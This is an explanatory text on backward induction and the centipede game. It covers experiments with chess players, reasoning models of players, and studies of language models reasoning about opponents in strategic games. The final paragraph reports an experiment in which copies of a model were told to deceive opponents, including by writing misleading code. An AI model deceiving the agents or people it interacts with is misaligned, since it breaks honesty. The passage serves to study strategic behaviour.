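Even in Palacios-Huerta and Volij's data, it isn't clear that stopping at the first move paid more than continuing. Eleven International and Federation Masters continued. Their opponents stopped in eight of these games, leaving the masters with $2, and in the other three the masters stopped at the third move and got $16. The masters averaged $5.82, more than the $4 they would have got by stopping at the first move. Eleven games are too few to settle the matter, but the opponents stopped less often than the 86% of the time that would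 justify stopping at the first move.

### Checking whether players can reason backwards

Perhaps the American chess players continued because they couldn't work out what to do. To test this, Levitt and colleagues also had them play two versions of Race to 100, in which players take turns adding a number to a running total and whoever reaches exactly 100 wins $10. In one version, each player adds a number from 1 to 9. The second player can always win this version by subtracting the first player's number from 10 and adding the result, which brings the total to 10, then 20, then 30 and so on.

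This strategy works against anybody, so the player doesn't have to believe that the opponent is rational. The players also can't increase their joint winnings by cooperating. The game therefore tests backward reasoning without testing trust. Levitt and colleagues acknowledge that it tests this reasoning only in a limited sense. A player has to plan her own moves from the end but doesn't have to work out which moves the opponent would prefer.

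In 57.3% of the pairs, at least one player had found the winning strategy by the time the total reached 10. The players did much worse when they could add any number from 1 to 10. The first player can then win by starting with 1 and bringing the total to 12, 23, 34 and so on. Only 12.6% of pairs solved this game on the first move, and almost two thirds didn't solve it until the total reached 78 or more. So even people who reason backwards for a living may fail to do it when the numbers don't form an obvious pattern.

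Fifteen players made the best move at every opportunity in both versions of Race to 100. Ten of them moved first in the centipede game, and none stopped on the first move. The fifteen stopped at only 17% of their opportunities, and the players who did worst at Race to 100 stopped about as often. Levitt and colleagues conclude that the centipede game is a poor test of whether people can reason backwards.

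This contrasts with the bargaining experiment, where teaching people backward induction changed their offers a lot. But the players in Johnson and colleagues' experiment knew that their computer opponent would follow the backward-induction strategy, while the chess players knew only that their opponent was probably another chess player. Knowing how to reason backwards is much less useful to a player who expects her opponent to continue than to one who trusts her opponent to reason backwards too.

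Doubt about the opponent doesn't explain everything either. At the sixth move, the second player gets $128 by stopping and $64 by continuing, with no further moves to predict. Yet 37% of the players who got that far continued. Two of the fifteen best players at Race to 100 reached this point, and both continued, giving up $64. They can hardly have miscalculated, so they were probably rewarding their opponents for earlier generosity. If so, the dollar amounts didn't fully describe their payoffs.

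One Grandmaster explained his decision by saying, "But this man is my friend. I can trust him. I will continue." He didn't know who his opponent was, only that it was probably another player at the tournament. Levitt and colleagues note that tournament players often cooperate, for example by agreeing to a draw before a game or to split the prize money 60–40 between winner and loser. A player who recognizes the opponent as a fellow chess player may therefore expect cooperation, whereas Palacios-Huerta and Volij take the same fact as evidence that the opponent is rational.

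### Low expectations and mistakes

Iriberri and colleagues tried to measure how many people continue for each reason. In the usual centipede games, several explanations predict the same moves, so the researchers designed sixteen versions in which the predictions differ as often as possible. The total amount of money grows in some versions and stays the same or shrinks in others.

The players chose a complete strategy for each game and learned nothing about anyone else's choices until the end. So nobody had to interpret a surprising move by an opponent, which is the problem critics of backward induction raise. Yet the players behaved much as people do when they take turns. In most of the games, only about 10% of them planned to stop at the first opportunity.

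Two models explained most of the other choices. In the level-*k* model, a player chooses a best response but expects the opponent to reason less deeply, and so doubts that the opponent reasons as far as backward induction requires. In *quantal response equilibrium*, players make mistakes, but less often when the mistakes would reduce their payoffs more. Their expectations about each other are accurate and take these mistakes into account.

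Each model fitted different players, and altruism and other unusual preferences explained very little. Some players therefore seem to continue because they have a low opinion of the opponent's reasoning, and others because they calculate imperfectly. Telling players that the opponent is rational would help the first group more, if they believed it, because the second group could still make mistakes.

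Large prizes don't seem to eliminate such mistakes. In *High-Stakes Failures of Backward Induction*, Klein Teeselink, van Dolder and colleagues (2022) examined more than 40 years of data from *The Price Is Right*, an American television show. In one part of the show, contestants take turns in a game that backward induction can solve.

### An AI model that doesn't use its own prediction

Experimenters can't easily ask people to predict an opponent without also making them think harder about their own move. AI models avoid this problem because separate calls to a model don't affect each other. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested a model called Jev, which assigns a probability to each option in a list without writing out any reasoning.

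Jev played 210 games with three options per player, and was told in each game's description that the opponent was rational and informed. In every game, repeatedly removing options that are worse than another option whatever the other player does leaves a single solution. That solution was sometimes also the option with the highest average payoff, but in "misleading" games a different option had the highest average.

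In one misleading game, Row chooses from A, B and C, and Column chooses from X, Y and Z. The table lists Row's payoff first and leaves out A, which gives Row only 12 against Z.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **B** | 54, 21 | 2, 9 | 83, 34 |
| **C** | 86, 56 | 85, 0 | 62, 99 |

Z gives Column the highest payoff whatever Row does, so a rational Column chooses Z and Row should choose B. But C has a higher average payoff than B (77.7 versus 46.3). Playing as Row, Jev gave C a probability of 79% and B 13%. When the researchers also told Jev that Column would play Z, its probability for B rose to 96%.

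The results for the other games were similar. Jev always chose correctly when one of its options was best whatever the opponent did. In misleading games it chose correctly only 33% of the time, no better than picking at random, and usually chose the option with the highest average payoff. Telling it to rule out the opponent's bad options first hardly helped. Once it knew the opponent's move, it was right 98% of the time.

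Jev therefore plays as if a rational opponent chose at random. Yet when the researchers asked it in a separate call to predict what a rational opponent would do, it was right 90% of the time. Its own choices were no better in games where its prediction was right (32% correct) than in games where it was wrong (35%). When the researchers wrote Jev's prediction into the description of the game and then asked it to choose, 94% of its choices were correct.

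The explanation that players can't make the inference therefore needs refining. Jev can usually predict the opponent's move and can choose a best response to a move it is given, but it doesn't do both in one call. Doubt is an unlikely explanation, because when Jev was given one of its own wrong predictions, it chose the best response to that prediction in 24 of 26 calls.

The 90% also overstates Jev's ability to work out what a rational opponent will do. Jev made most of its correct predictions by picking the option with the highest average payoff for the opponent, which happened to be the right answer in most of these games. Every game described the opponent as rational, so comparing the games shows what else Jev needed, but not whether that description helped. Since Jev is designed for quick choices, we shouldn't expect the same failure from models that reason at length before they answer.

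### Descriptions of the opponent's reasoning

Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, told four language models how many steps the opponent reasons, from zero to nine, which is more specific than "the opponent is rational". The models were Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek v4 Pro, and most could reason before choosing.

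In one of the four games, each player names a whole number from 50 to 70 and receives that many points. A player who names exactly 2 less than the opponent gets 24 extra points, and one who names 1 less gets 8 extra. An opponent that doesn't reason names 70. The best response is 68, which earns 92 points. The best response to 68 is 66, and so on down to 50. If the opponent reasons three steps, it names 64, so the model should name 62.

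Knowing only that the opponent is rational wouldn't help much here. A player can't undercut 50 by exactly 2, so the best response to 50 is 70, and the sequence starts again. Every even number from 50 to 70 is therefore a best response to another number in the sequence, and all eleven are rationalizable, even if rationality is common knowledge. A description of the opponent's starting point and depth of reasoning narrows the eleven to one.

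The models used such descriptions well, even for opponents that reasoned many steps. When they made mistakes, they generally miscounted the steps and then chose the correct best response to the wrong count. They did much worse when they were given 30 of the opponent's past moves, which included some random variation, instead of the description. To use these moves, a model first has to work out how deeply the opponent reasons. The models did better when they wrote out their reasoning about the opponent's thinking.

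These results partly depend on using unfamiliar games. Standard games may appear in language models' training data, so a model could reproduce a good move without working it out. Zhang and Sarkar changed the payoffs to make this less likely, and made sure each depth of reasoning they tested led to a different move.

### Reading the opponent's code

Players who can read the opponent's program have no doubt about how it chooses, so they can mispredict it only by making a mistake in working out what the program does. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well language models work this out, using 239 programs that people had written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The model had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all of the first ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

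The best model tested, OpenAI's o4-mini, predicted correctly about 88% of the time. Its accuracy was about the same after the researchers removed the comments and the names of the strategies, and fell only to 84.2% when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless one, so helpful names weren't the main reason for its accuracy. Programs that made random choices were harder for the models to predict.

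Having the code wasn't enough for the weaker models unless they also reasoned about it. Given the same code, Mistral Small was right 40.2% of the time when it answered immediately and 79.7% when it worked through the code step by step. Even o4-mini was wrong about one program in eight, although it only had to follow the code for ten rounds against the simplest possible opponent.

In a further experiment, the researchers had copies of another model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. After each match, each copy could read its opponent's last program and rewrite its own. The researchers told some copies to deceive their opponents if this would benefit them, including by writing misleading code. These copies tried to exploit their opponents but didn't earn much more than the opponents did.
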